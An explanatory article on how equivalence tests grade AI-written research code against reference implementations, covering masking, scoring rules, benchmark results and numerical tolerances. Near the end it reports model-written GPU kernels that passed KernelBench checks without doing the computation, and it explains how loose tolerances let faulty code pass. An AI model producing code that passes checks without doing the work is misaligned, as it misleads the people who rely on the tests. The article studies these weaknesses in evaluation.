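# Testing agent-written research code against reference implementations

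## What does an equivalence test check?

An equivalence test checks a piece of code by running it and a trusted reference version on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. AI researchers use such tests to measure how well language models write scientific code. They take a recent paper published with its code, delete part of that code, and give a model the paper and the rest of the repository (the collection of files that makes up a software project). The model writes the missing part, and a script checks whether the new version behaves like the original. Several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, work this way. *Benchmarking PhD-Level Coding in 3D Geometric Computer Vision* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ResearchCodeBench deletes the fragments critical to a paper's contribution. The same paper introduces GeoCodeBench, which does this for code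 that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from images.

### A loss function, rewritten

Suppose a paper proposes a new loss function, the formula that measures how bad a model's errors are during training. For an error e, the loss is e²/2 when e is between −1 and 1, and |e| − 1/2 otherwise, so that a few large errors don't dominate training. (This is the Huber loss, used here as a stand-in for whatever a new paper might define.) The paper's repository contains a short function that takes a batch of errors and returns their average loss.

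A benchmark builder deletes the body of that function. The deleted lines are the *masked segment*. The builder keeps the authors' original code as the *reference implementation*, whose behaviour the tests treat as correct. The code the model writes to fill the gap is the *candidate*.

A *unit test* is a small program that runs one piece of code on chosen inputs and checks the result. An *equivalence test* does this by comparing the result with the reference's. For example, if the reference returns 0.10 for the errors 0.2 and 0.6, the candidate must also return 0.10 for those errors, within a small tolerance for rounding. This example is fairly typical. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) drew 28 tasks from 23 papers on language modelling, and training objectives were among the two most common kinds of code it masked.

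Now suppose the model wrote a candidate that uses only half of the formula, e²/2, for every error. On errors of 0.2 and 0.6, this candidate also returns 0.10, so it passes. On a single error of 3, the reference returns 2.5 and the candidate returns 4.5. If no test includes an error larger than 1, the result is a *false pass*, which means that the code is judged correct even though it departs from the method.

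An equivalence test can just as easily make the opposite mistake, a *false failure*, in which it rejects code that validly implements the method. Suppose the paper gives the formula for a single error but doesn't specify whether to average or add the losses in a batch. The reference averages them, and a second model writes a candidate that adds them. The candidate returns 0.20 where the reference returns 0.10, so it fails, although nothing in the paper rules out adding.

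### Every valid input, or the inputs tried

A passing equivalence test shows only that the candidate and the reference gave matching outputs on the inputs tested. We want to know whether they give equal outputs on every valid input, meaning every input the function is supposed to handle.

Testing every possible input is impractical even for tiny functions. A function of two ordinary 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need nearly 600 years. Functions in machine learning often take arrays of thousands of numbers. A mathematical proof could cover all inputs at once, but Jain (2026), in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, points out that formal specifications are expensive to write and require specialised expertise. People therefore test a sample of inputs. Jain's dissertation describes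 an unusually large sample, in which researchers compared a 3,000-line C compression library with an AI system's Rust translation on 1,000,000 inputs. Tests of research code use far fewer inputs. Yan and colleagues prepared around three test cases per task, while Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SciReplicate-Bench*, and Li and colleagues each used ten.

But the number of inputs alone does little to determine whether a test catches a fault. The faulty candidate above would pass a test on a thousand errors between −1 and 1 but fail on a single error of 3.

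If both programs are deterministic, a single mismatch beyond the tolerance shows that they differ, but no number of matches shows that they are the same. A difference from the reference is not necessarily an error, because the test compares the candidate with the reference code, not with the paper. If the reference code has a bug or does something the paper does not describe, a candidate that follows the paper exactly will fail.

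### Where the right answer comes from

Any test needs some standard for the output, and there is more than one way to get it.

One way is to run the reference in advance and save its outputs. Yan and colleagues did this. Their annotators recorded inputs and the matching outputs while reproducing each paper's code, and a script later compared the candidate's outputs with the record. Nobody has to run the reference again to test a candidate, which is convenient when the reference is slow or hard to install. But a builder who wants to add a new input, such as an error of 3 in the loss-function test, has to run the reference again. Saved outputs also depend on the machine and library versions that produced them, and a candidate may run under different ones.

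The alternative is to run the reference during the test. Each GeoCodeBench test passes the same inputs to the original function and the model's version, then asserts that the outputs match. Adding a new input takes almost no work, because the reference computes the expected output. Both versions also run on the same machine with the same libraries, so a change in a library is more likely to shift both outputs together.

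A programmer can also test code without a reference by checking properties that any correct version must have. For example, the loss should be zero when the error is zero, it should never be negative, and it should be the same for errors of −2 and 2. These checks are less likely to reject unusual but valid code. The candidate that adds instead of averaging satisfies all three properties, but so does the candidate that omits half of the formula. Many different functions can share a few properties, and a paper's contribution usually lies in the exact function. Li and colleagues draw on both approaches. They choose some inputs to probe geometric invariances and degenerate cases, but they still judge a candidate by whether its outputs match the reference's.

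### Why not compare the text?

An equivalence test runs the code because textual similarity is an unreliable guide to behaviour. Flipping one sign in a loss function barely changes the text, but it makes training push the model the wrong way. Code can also look very different from the reference and behave the same. For years researchers compared the text, which takes less compute, either by requiring an exact match or by using BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short runs of words two texts share.

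A translated function can differ from the reference text and still return the same outputs. In *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) trained a model to translate functions between C++, Java and Python. They measured computational accuracy, which counts a translation as correct if it gives the same output as the reference for every test input. From C++ to Java, only 3.1% of the translations were identical to the reference text, but 60.9% returned the expected outputs. An exact-match rule would have rejected about 95% of the working translations.

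Li and colleagues describe a similar case in research code. The task involved epipolar distance, which measures how well a point in one photograph fits its counterpart in another. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 used different matrices and coordinates, but their solutions were mathematically equivalent and both passed every test.

More elaborate text-similarity scores are of limited help, because they can still favor the model that solves fewer tasks. CodeBLEU also compares programs' grammatical structure and data flow, and Xiang and colleagues reported it alongside execution results for models from 2024 and early 2025. With the same agent tools, GPT-4o mini scored higher on CodeBLEU than o3-mini at medium reasoning effort (0.303 against 0.283) but solved fewer of the 100 tasks (17 against 24). *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a method for training code-writing models, uses CodeBLEU to monitor training but not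 to choose between models.

### HumanEval and pass@1

Scoring by execution became the norm for language models with HumanEval, a benchmark that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's Codex model. They credited Lachaux and colleagues, and a 2019 paper on turning pseudocode into code, with using the idea earlier. HumanEval has 164 small Python problems. Each gives the model a function's name and a description of what it should do, and the result is checked for correctness with unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because the models had already trained on a large part of GitHub, which includes solutions to well-known exercises. They also compared BLEU scores with the test results and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

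Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all of its tests, averaged over the problems. To estimate it, one draws n attempts, where n is at least k, counts the number c that pass, and computes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. With five attempts of which two pass, pass@2 comes to 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. For k = 1 the formula shrinks to c/n, here 0.4. So *pass@1* is simply the share of single attempts that pass every test, and it is the figure that most reports of coding ability quote. The largest Codex model scored 28.8% in 2021. Given 100 attempts per problem, a version with further training on standalone functions produced at least one passing program for 77.5% of the problems, which shows how much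 the choice of k matters when one compares scores.

An equivalence test can only catch errors on the inputs it includes. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reran HumanEval with a much larger set of tests, checking the models' programs against trusted solutions. Nearly all scores fell, pass@1 by as much as 19.3%, because some programs that had passed the few original tests were wrong on other inputs.

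### Equivalence tests for real repositories

HumanEval's method is hard to apply to research code. A person can work out by hand that adding one to each number in [1, 2, 3] gives [2, 3, 4], but nobody can work out by hand what a function should return when it takes three large arrays and a trained network. The function also may not run without particular files, settings and other parts of the project.

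Software engineers have long tested one program against another on the same inputs, a practice called differential testing, and Lachaux and colleagues had already applied it to translated functions. For language models that write code inside existing repositories, the design seems to have first appeared in *R2E* (Jain, Shetty and colleagues, 2024). Earlier benchmarks of that sort mostly relied on exact match and BLEU, since public repositories seldom come with good tests. *R2E* uses GPT-4 Turbo to write an *equivalence test harness* for each function, which consists of test cases and the setup the function needs to run. The original function stays available during the test and provides the expected outputs.

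One example is a function that builds an index of radio-signal recordings. The harness creates a temporary folder of recordings, runs the model's function and the original on it, and compares the number of entries and each entry's size and position in the file. "Equal outputs" here means only that these values match. A language model selected which parts of the output to compare, and a candidate function could differ elsewhere and still pass.

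Jain and colleagues also tested the harnesses by running each one with the original function in both roles, and discarded it if the function failed to match itself. For functions that depend only on code in their own file, 52.4% of the harnesses passed, compared with 35.4% when GPT-4 Turbo had to predict the expected outputs instead of getting them from the original function. For functions that depend on other files, the advantage was small, 35.0% against 30.7%, presumably because most of the difficulty there is getting the code to run at all. The finished benchmark had 246 tasks from 137 repositories, with an average of 11.5 tests per task. Jain and colleagues were careful to describe what the tests establish as "observational equivalence" over a set of inputs, and called even their well-covered tests "a softer check".

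R2E also left out functions that need graphics processors, because they are awkward to test in the ordinary way. Leaving them out would exclude much machine-learning research, so anyone who builds such tests from papers has to handle them. The approach has also spread from single functions to entire programs. In *ProgramGym* (2026), agents reproduce a complete program, and the tests compare its outward behaviour with that of an executable built from the original repository.

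Equivalence tests are one of several ways to grade research code. Experts can break a paper down into a rubric, a long list of requirements that a grader checks one by one. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents rebuild whole papers from scratch, uses this method with a language model as the grader. A language model can also judge a single function by reading it, without running any code. Another option is to run the full experiment and compare its final number, such as an accuracy, with the number in the paper. This tests the method as a whole, but it may require a complete training run and gives little indication of where a mistake is.

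## How do ResearchCodeBench and similar benchmarks mask, test and score code?

Building an equivalence test from a research paper requires getting the paper's code running, choosing which lines to remove, writing tests for those lines, and turning the test results into a score. ResearchCodeBench, SciReplicate-Bench, LMR-Bench and GeoCodeBench each do this differently. The best models tested scored around 40% or below on all four, but these results should not be treated as the same finding, because the benchmarks use three different scoring formulas, give the models different information and remove different kinds of code.

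### ResearchCodeBench

*ResearchCodeBench* (Tianyu Hua, Harper Hua and colleagues, 2025) contains 212 coding challenges made from 20 machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025 that came with public code. The model receives the full paper. According to AIMS's record of the benchmark, which a Stanford University lab maintains, the model also receives the file surrounding the missing code, and curated tests then check whether the completed code works.

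The missing piece need not be a whole function. *MMSciCode* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer benchmark of the same kind, classes ResearchCodeBench as fill-in-the-blank completion, and SciReplicate-Bench and LMR-Bench as function-level generation. A smaller gap can leave clues that a model doesn't get when it has to write the whole function. In the Huber loss example, if only the line that handles large errors is missing, the line above it, which handles small errors, still shows the model how the authors name their variables and where the formula switches.

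Hua and colleagues ran 32 language models with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Each model therefore gives one answer per challenge, and luck plays little part in which answer that is. The score is a version of pass@1, but Hua and colleagues weight each success by the number of lines of code in the answer. Let ℓᵢ be the number of lines in segment i, and let sᵢ be 1 if the model solved that segment and 0 if it did not. The score is then

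Σ ℓᵢsᵢ / Σ ℓᵢ,

or the share of all masked lines that belong to solved segments. A 30-line segment counts fifteen times as much as a two-line segment.

Weighting segments by length is reasonable because a long segment usually holds more of the method, and without weights a model could get a lot of credit from one-line gaps. But length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Li and colleagues describe a short, simple function in GeoCodeBench that approximates the output of an event camera (a sensor that records changes in brightness), and all eight models tested got it wrong. Yan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their LMR-Bench results to see which task features predicted success, and the length of the target code had no significant effect. With only 28 tasks, though, their analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

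The best models scored under 40%. The project page describes this as solving fewer than 40% of the challenges, but the chart beside it shows scores weighted by lines of code. A model with a weighted score of 40% might have solved many more than 85 of the 212 challenges (about 40%) if it did best on the short ones, or fewer if it did best on the long ones. AIMS has released results for individual items, each marked 1 or 0, so in principle anyone can calculate the unweighted share. Hua and colleagues also add challenges contributed by other researchers, so a score from a later version may cover a different set of tasks.

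### Choosing papers and getting the code to run

An equivalence test needs a reference implementation that runs, but much published research code doesn't run without repairs, so benchmark builders are selective about which code they use.

Xiang and colleagues built SciReplicate-Bench from papers accepted in 2024 at leading natural language processing conferences. They dropped survey papers and GitHub repositories with fewer than five stars. Researchers then reviewed the remaining candidates by hand and removed papers that needed too much computing power, had badly organized code or unclear documentation, left out data preparation steps, or had drawn complaints from people who could not reproduce the results. For each remaining paper, annotators installed the software and tried to repeat the experiments, and they excluded the repository if they hit errors they could not fix. The final set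 has 100 tasks from 36 papers.

Yan and colleagues gave a similar job to twelve NLP researchers, who picked method papers from the previous five years. Each paper had to explain its method in enough detail to implement and have an official, up-to-date repository in which the authors had resolved most reported problems. The annotators also wrote instructions for building a Docker container for each paper. A container packages code with the exact libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on different computers. Research repositories often depend on old versions of libraries that conflict with one another, so without a container a candidate could fail for reasons unrelated to the code the model wrote.

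Some filtering of this sort is unavoidable, but it leaves repositories that are tidier and better documented than research code in general. High scores therefore show that a model can fill gaps in well-kept projects, which is probably easier than working in the ones the annotators discarded.

Other filters raise the difficulty. For GeoCodeBench, Li and colleagues had Cursor, an AI code editor, suggest 10 to 20 functions per repository. Many were trivial or only supporting code, so researchers in 3D vision reviewed them and kept three to five that were central to the paper and practical to test. The final benchmark has 100 functions from 47 repositories, or about two each, so more must have dropped out later. All the papers appeared at 2025 conferences.

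### Cutting the gap

Once the code runs, the builder has to decide which lines to remove. This is simple when the researchers put the method in its own function, since the builder can delete the function's body and leave its name and inputs in place. Often they didn't, and may instead have computed a new loss in the middle of a long training script, among lines that load data and print progress.

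Xiang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both handled this by refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. For the loss, an annotator moves the relevant lines into a new function that takes the model's predictions and the correct answers and returns the loss. The training script then calls that function, and a test can call it too without training anything. Xiang and colleagues refactored every repository this way. They also removed randomness so that each function returns the same output every time, and they left out papers whose implementation was too scattered to gather into one place.

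Refactoring means that the reference implementation is no longer exactly the code published with the paper. If the annotator makes a mistake while moving code, the tests will treat the mistake as correct. Rerunning the original experiments before refactoring won't catch such a mistake.

One LMR-Bench task, based on the 2023 paper on direct preference optimization (DPO), masks a function called `preference_loss`. DPO trains a language model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The file given to the model still contains the function's name, its inputs and a description of each input. The model's instruction is to implement the DPO loss from the paper, and it may ignore three settings that switch on variants of the method.

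The function receives the log-probability of each answer under the model in training and under the original model. Write a₁ and a₂ for the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer under the model in training, and b₁ and b₂ for the same two answers under the original model. Then

d = (a₁ − b₁) − (a₂ − b₂)

measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer. The DPO loss is

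−log σ(βd), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β is a setting that usually lies between 0.1 and 0.5.

Yan and colleagues show a failed attempt at this task by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, running on OpenAI's o4-mini. The agent got nearly everything right but divided by β instead of multiplying, which gives −log σ(d/β). If β is 0.1 and d is 2, the reference code returns 0.598, while the agent's code returns a number so close to zero that training would nearly stop. If β is 1, the two formulas are identical, so a test can catch this error only if it uses another value of β.

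GeoCodeBench tasks look much the same, except that Li and colleagues also supply a template that specifies the imports, inputs and outputs. The template lets a script extract and run the answer, and it makes a model less likely to lose marks over formatting. On average, the paper is about 20,200 tokens long, the file with the gap about 3,800, and the reference function only about 750.

### Writing the tests

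The benchmark builders had to write their own tests. Xiang et al. and Yan et al. both took test inputs from the datasets each paper used. Yan et al. also used language models to help write the tests and had people check the results.

Li and colleagues automated more of the work by giving Cursor the original function and the masked version and having it write ten tests, which experts then reviewed. The tests covered both ordinary and extreme inputs. Inputs from a real dataset show whether the candidate works on the data the method was made for, but they may contain few odd cases, such as a triangle with no area or a camera that hasn't moved. Generated inputs can include those cases on purpose.

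Time seems to be the main reason to automate. Xiang and colleagues estimate that annotation took about 12 hours per paper, or about 430 hours for 36 papers and a little over four hours per task. Yan and colleagues say the cost of PhD-level annotators is the main obstacle to a larger benchmark. With annotation this slow and expensive, benchmark builders have to choose between more tasks and more tests per task, and LMR-Bench has few of either.

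### Three scoring rules

After the tests have run, each task has a number of passed tests pᵢ out of a total Tᵢ, and the builder has to boil all of these down to one figure. ResearchCodeBench uses the line-weighted formula above. Xiang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues count a task as solved only if every test passes, and report the share of tasks solved. Li and colleagues give partial credit. Their pass rate is

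(1/N) Σ pᵢ/Tᵢ,

where N is the number of tasks. It is the average share of tests passed.

These rules can produce very different scores from the same results. Suppose a benchmark has three masked segments, of 2, 8 and 30 lines, with ten tests each. A model passes all ten tests on the 2-line and 8-line segments and six of ten on the 30-line segment.

- With line weighting, the model gets credit for 2 + 8 = 10 lines out of 40, so it scores 25%. (This assumes that a segment with any failed test earns nothing.)
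- If every test must pass, the model has solved two tasks out of three and scores 66.7%.
- The mean share of tests passed is (1 + 1 + 0.6)/3, or 86.7%.

The choice of rule can also change which model wins. Call the model above Model A, and add two others with different strengths.

| | Tests passed on the 2-, 8- and 30-line segments | Line-weighted score | Share of tasks with every test passed | Mean share of tests passed |
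|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10, 10, 6 | 25% | **66.7%** | 86.7% |
| Model B | 4, 5, 10 | **75%** | 33.3% | 63.3% |
| Model C | 9, 9, 9 | 0% | 0% | **90%** |

Each scoring rule ranks a different model first. Model B comes first under line weighting because it solved the long segment. Model C has a small fault in everything it wrote, perhaps an edge case it always misses, so it comes first with partial credit and last without it.

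We can say a little about how the rules relate in general. The mean share of tests passed is never lower than the share of tasks fully solved, because partial credit can only add to the total. Line weighting can go either way. It equals the plain share of segments solved plus a correction,

Cov(ℓ, s)/ℓ̄,

where ℓ̄ is the average length of a segment and Cov(ℓ, s) is the covariance between length and success. The correction is positive if the model does better on long segments and negative if it does better on short ones. For Model A it is −41.7 percentage points, which takes 66.7% down to 25%. To convert a published line-weighted score into a plain one, a reader would need to know which segments the model solved.

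The number of tests also matters, but only under some scoring rules. Suppose a faulty candidate gives the right output on 70% of inputs, and the test inputs are independent random draws. It passes all of three tests with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, and all of ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If every test must pass, a benchmark with three tests per task will accept this candidate far more often than one with ten. With partial credit, the expected score is 70% in both cases. So LMR-Bench and SciReplicate-Bench are not equally strict, even though both require every test to pass.

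Someone who plans to use the code will care most about the share of tasks with every test passed, since a loss function that is right on six inputs out of ten is no use in an experiment. Partial credit is better at separating weak models, which might all score close to zero under the stricter rule. But it can reward code for passing the easy tests, and a function that always returns zero may pass one or two.

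### The headline results

| | ResearchCodeBench | SciReplicate-Bench | LMR-Bench | GeoCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 212 segments from 20 papers | 100 functions from 36 papers | 28 tasks from 23 papers | 100 functions from 47 repositories |
| Field and date of papers | Machine learning, 2024–2025 | NLP, 2024 | Language modelling, five years up to 2025 | 3D vision, 2025 |
| What the model receives | Full paper and surrounding file | Text of the algorithm and function header; agents can search for more | Paper, target file, instruction and related code | Paper, file with the gap, and template |
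| Tests per task | Curated tests | 10 | About 3 | 10 |
| Score | Share of masked lines in solved segments | Share of tasks with every test passed | Share of tasks with every test passed | Mean share of tests passed |
| Best result | Under 40% | 39% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with agent tools) | 42.9% (GPT-4.1 and o4-mini) | 36.6% (GPT-5) |

The SciReplicate-Bench figure depends heavily on tools. Without them, a model gets only the LaTeX source of the passage describing the algorithm and the header of the function it has to write. With only these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 7 of the 100 tasks, and no model solved more than 8. Claude solved 39 with Sci-Reproducer, a pair of agents that Xiang and colleagues built to search the paper, its references and the repository, and to run code. Most of the gain came from access to the repository. Claude solved 32 tasks with only the code tools and 5 with only the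 paper tools.

Xiang and colleagues also tried to measure whether a model had understood the algorithm, separately from whether its code worked. They told the model to label each step of its code with a comment and treated the comments as points in a graph, with a link wherever one step uses a variable that an earlier step defined or changed. GPT-4o matched these points to the ones in a reference graph. The score adds up the weights of the matched points and links, with larger weights for more complex steps. Without tools, the models averaged 0.731 on this measure, while their code almost never passed. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the models can follow the logic of an algorithm but struggle to implement it. That may be right, but some of the gap comes from the scoring rules, because a model gets partial credit for each matched step in the graph but no credit for a function unless it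 passes all ten tests.

LMR-Bench has 28 tasks, so each is worth 3.6 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solved 12 tasks (42.9%) and GPT-4o solved 11, so first and last place differ by one task. If we treat the 28 tasks as a random sample of tasks of this kind, a 95% confidence interval around 42.9% runs from roughly 25% to 61%. That is enough tasks to show that these models often failed, but too few to rank them. The same calculation for Claude's 39 out of 100 on SciReplicate-Bench gives a range of about 29% to 49%.

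GPT-5's 36.6% on GeoCodeBench is consistent with very different numbers of correct functions. If each of the 100 functions has ten tests, GPT-5 passed the equivalent of 366 tests out of 1,000. It could have passed every test on 36 functions and almost none on the rest, or passed three or four tests on every function without writing any of them correctly. The true result is presumably somewhere in between.

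That score also averages over two kinds of task. Some 55% of the functions test what Li and colleagues call general 3D capability, such as converting between coordinate systems or applying a standard formula from optics. The other 45% test research capability, which covers a paper's new algorithm or an unusual combination of existing steps. GPT-5 scored 42.8% on the general functions and 29.1% on the research functions. Had the benchmark included only the research functions, which seem closer to what ResearchCodeBench masks, the best result would have been 29.1%. (Claude Sonnet 4.5, second overall with 31.1%, would have dropped to fifth.)

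### Why the scores cannot be compared

GPT-4o was tested on both SciReplicate-Bench and LMR-Bench, which allows a rough comparison. Both benchmarks use papers about language processing and require every test to pass. With a single prompt and no tools, GPT-4o scored 4% on SciReplicate-Bench and 39.3% on LMR-Bench. Because the model was the same, the tenfold difference must come from the benchmarks.

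Several causes are plausible. LMR-Bench prompts include the target file and related code from elsewhere in the repository. SciReplicate-Bench gives the model no repository code unless it has code tools, so without them it has to guess the names of helper functions. About 80% of outputs produced without the tools contained what Xiang and colleagues count as syntax errors. LMR-Bench also has fewer tests per task and older papers, some so well known that GPT-4o may have seen their code in training. Nobody has separated these effects.

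Agents had opposite effects on GPT-4o's scores on two benchmarks. Sci-Reproducer raised its score on SciReplicate-Bench from 4% to 27%, but when Yan and colleagues gave it the OpenHands agent on LMR-Bench, its score fell from 39.3% to 25%. Neither result alone is a reliable guide to whether agents help in general. The results probably differ because the LMR-Bench prompt already contained the relevant code, so the agent had less to gain from searching and could still get sidetracked.

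ResearchCodeBench has more tasks than LMR-Bench or SciReplicate-Bench, but a table of a dozen benchmarks by Xia and colleagues can make it look like the smallest of the three. The table lists 20 examples for ResearchCodeBench, 23 for LMR-Bench and 100 for SciReplicate-Bench, but the first two figures are for papers and the third is for tasks.

A score from one of these benchmarks is useful for comparing models on that benchmark, provided that they had the same prompt and tools and the gap is larger than chance would produce. But the gap between 36.6% on GeoCodeBench and 42.9% on LMR-Bench does not show that 3D vision is harder for models than language modelling, because the scores also depend on how each benchmark awards credit and how many tests it runs. Under GeoCodeBench's partial-credit rule, the LMR-Bench score would have stayed the same or risen, and with ten tests per task instead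 of three, it would probably have fallen.

### Scores from 2026

Scores for 2026 models on these four benchmarks are hard to find, if any exist. The best results in the table come from models released in 2025, and many of the other models date from 2024. AIMS lists ResearchCodeBench as not saturated, meaning that models have not reached the top of its scale. But the published scores of under 40% are from 2025 and are a poor guide to how current models would score.

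The closest substitute is MMSciCode, which Xia and colleagues published in July 2026. It has 624 functions from 285 papers, in Python, C/C++ and R. Most of the papers appeared in *Nature Communications* and cover fields such as biology and physics, and some are from a 2025 machine-learning conference. Experts built the tasks much as they were built for the older benchmarks. Each function has 7.2 tests on average, and the original function has to pass all of its tests. The work took 21 annotators about 1,400 hours in total, or a little over two hours per function.

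The best model working from a single prompt, GPT-5.4, scored 59.9%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 88.8% using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 55.6% on its own. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of functions (6 out of 7 in the smallest category, for instance), so each function is evidently marked either right or wrong. For comparison, Xia and colleagues had six specialists each solve five problems in their own field. The specialists got 60% right without outside resources, 86.7% with textbooks and the internet, and only 93.3% (28 of 30) even after revising their remaining errors while looking at the reference solutions.

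MMSciCode seems to be easier than GeoCodeBench, perhaps because its prompts include a summary of what the function is for and a list of key implementation points. Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 23.5% on GeoCodeBench and 49.7% on MMSciCode. That 26-point difference is larger than the 23 points between GPT-5's 36.6% on GeoCodeBench and GPT-5.4's 59.9% on MMSciCode, which suggests that the gap between the GPT scores does not reflect a year of progress.

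GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and many of the weaker models each solved 5 of the 44 C/C++ functions (11.4%). GPT-5.4-Mini solved 6, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model from 2024, solved 4. Scores should vary more among models that differ this much in ability, so something other than coding skill probably decides most of these tasks. A single prompt may lack details that the code needs to compile. Claude Code, which can open the project's other files and run the code, solved 35.

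## How close must two outputs be to count as the same?

These benchmarks all give credit when a candidate's output matches the reference's. If a function returns whole numbers or yes/no answers, a match can mean identical outputs. But most machine-learning code computes with fractions, and requiring identical outputs would reject a lot of correct code. The benchmark builder therefore has to choose a *tolerance*, the largest difference that still counts as a match.

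### Why correct programs return different numbers

Computers can't store most fractions exactly. The standard 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits of each number and rounds off the rest, and the computer rounds again after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, though neither result is caused by a bug.

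Machine-learning code often uses shorter number formats to save memory and time, and these round more coarsely. A single rounding changes a number by at most 0.000006% in float32, a 32-bit format, but by up to 0.39% in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Subtraction can magnify the rounding error. In float32, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because neighboring float32 numbers of that size are 8 apart and the sum rounds back to 100,000,000. If the program subtracts first and then adds the 1, it gets 1.

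Hardware can also change the output. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many threads and then combines the partial sums, and another GPU or library version may split it differently. In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) measured how two NVIDIA GPUs add up the products in a matrix multiplication. One appeared to cut off low-order digits after every 8 products, and the other after every 16. Ordinary coding choices can also cause differences. Xiang and colleagues note that a cross-entropy loss written by hand can return slightly different values from PyTorch's built-in version.

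These errors grow with the length of the sum. If each rounding is off by at most a fraction u, a sum of n terms can be off by about n·u in the worst case, relative to the sum of the terms' absolute values. In practice many errors cancel, so √n·u is usually a better estimate. For a million float32 numbers, the worst case is about 6% and the typical error is about 0.006%. A tolerance that covers every possible rounding error would therefore be too loose to catch many real mistakes.

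### The tolerance formula

Most numerical tests use the same rule. If a is the candidate's output and b is the reference's, they match when

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol·|b|.

The *relative tolerance*, rtol, allows an error in proportion to the size of the reference value. With rtol = 0.01, a reference value of 200 allows an error of 2. The *absolute tolerance*, atol, allows a fixed error regardless of the reference value. A test needs an absolute tolerance when the correct answer is zero, because 1% of zero is zero and any rounding error would fail the test. For arrays, every element must be within tolerance.

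The defaults vary widely, as the documentation for NumPy, for NumPy's *assert_allclose* and for PyTorch's *torch.testing* shows.

| Function | Number format | rtol | atol |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy `allclose` | any | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
| NumPy `assert_allclose` | any | 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| PyTorch `assert_close` | float64 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| PyTorch `assert_close` | float32 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| PyTorch `assert_close` | float16 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
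| PyTorch `assert_close` | bfloat16 | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |

The absolute term has more influence than it seems to. Under PyTorch's float32 defaults, it is larger than the relative term for every reference value below about 7.7 in magnitude. NumPy's documentation warns about small values. `allclose` treats 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁹ as close, although the second is twice the first.

It isn't clear where some of these numbers came from. In a blog post, drisspg (2025) compared PyTorch's default relative tolerances with the largest error that one rounding can cause. The float32 default is about 22 times that error, and the float64 default is about 900 million times. drisspg looked for a derivation of the exact values but didn't find one.

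The functions also differ in how they treat shape and data type. NumPy's `allclose` stretches arrays of different shapes to fit each other where it can, so a candidate that returns the single number 0.5 matches a reference that returns a thousand copies of 0.5. PyTorch's `assert_close` requires the same shape and, by default, the same data type.

### A variance divided by the wrong number

Suppose a paper specifies a variance that divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1, where n is the number of data points. The reference does this, but the candidate divides by n. The candidate's answer is then too small by exactly 1/n of the correct value.

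With 256 data points, the candidate's output differs from the reference by 0.39%, so it passes a test with rtol = 0.01 and fails one with rtol = 0.00001 (with atol = 0 in both). With 8 data points, the difference is 12.5%, and the candidate fails both tests. In general, a test misses this bug whenever the number of data points, n, is at least 1/rtol, which is 100 at the looser tolerance and 100,000 at the stricter one. A builder who can't tighten the tolerance can still expose the bug with a smaller input.

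A nonzero atol can hide the error again, however strict rtol is. If the true variance is 0.0001, the candidate's result on 8 points is off by only 0.0000125, which is within an atol of 0.0001.

The number format also limits how small a difference a test can detect. The 0.39% gap at n = 256 equals the largest error from a single rounding in bfloat16. If both programs store their answers in that format, the two variances round to the same number or to neighboring ones, so no tolerance can reliably separate this bug from ordinary rounding.

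### Too loose and too tight

Much of the recent evidence on tolerances comes from GPU kernels, small programs that carry out an operation on a graphics processor. In KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark, a model rewrites PyTorch operations as faster kernels, and a test compares their outputs with PyTorch's. According to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), the test sets both atol and rtol to 10⁻⁴ for float32 and 10⁻² for the 16-bit formats.

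One KernelBench problem asks for a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The list has 393,216 entries, so the average share is about 0.0000025. This is so small that a kernel that returns only zeros is within either tolerance. It would also pass under PyTorch's float32 defaults, because the largest share on the benchmark's inputs is about 0.000004. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* describes two model-written kernels that passed without doing the computation.

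In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) planted thousands of small faults in correct kernels and counted how many passed the check with both tolerances at 10⁻². The check missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but 78.6% of precision faults, such as keeping a running total in 16 bits instead of 32. It would presumably miss fewer at KernelBench's stricter float32 setting. Some precision faults may also be harmless in research code, for example in a metric reported to one decimal place.

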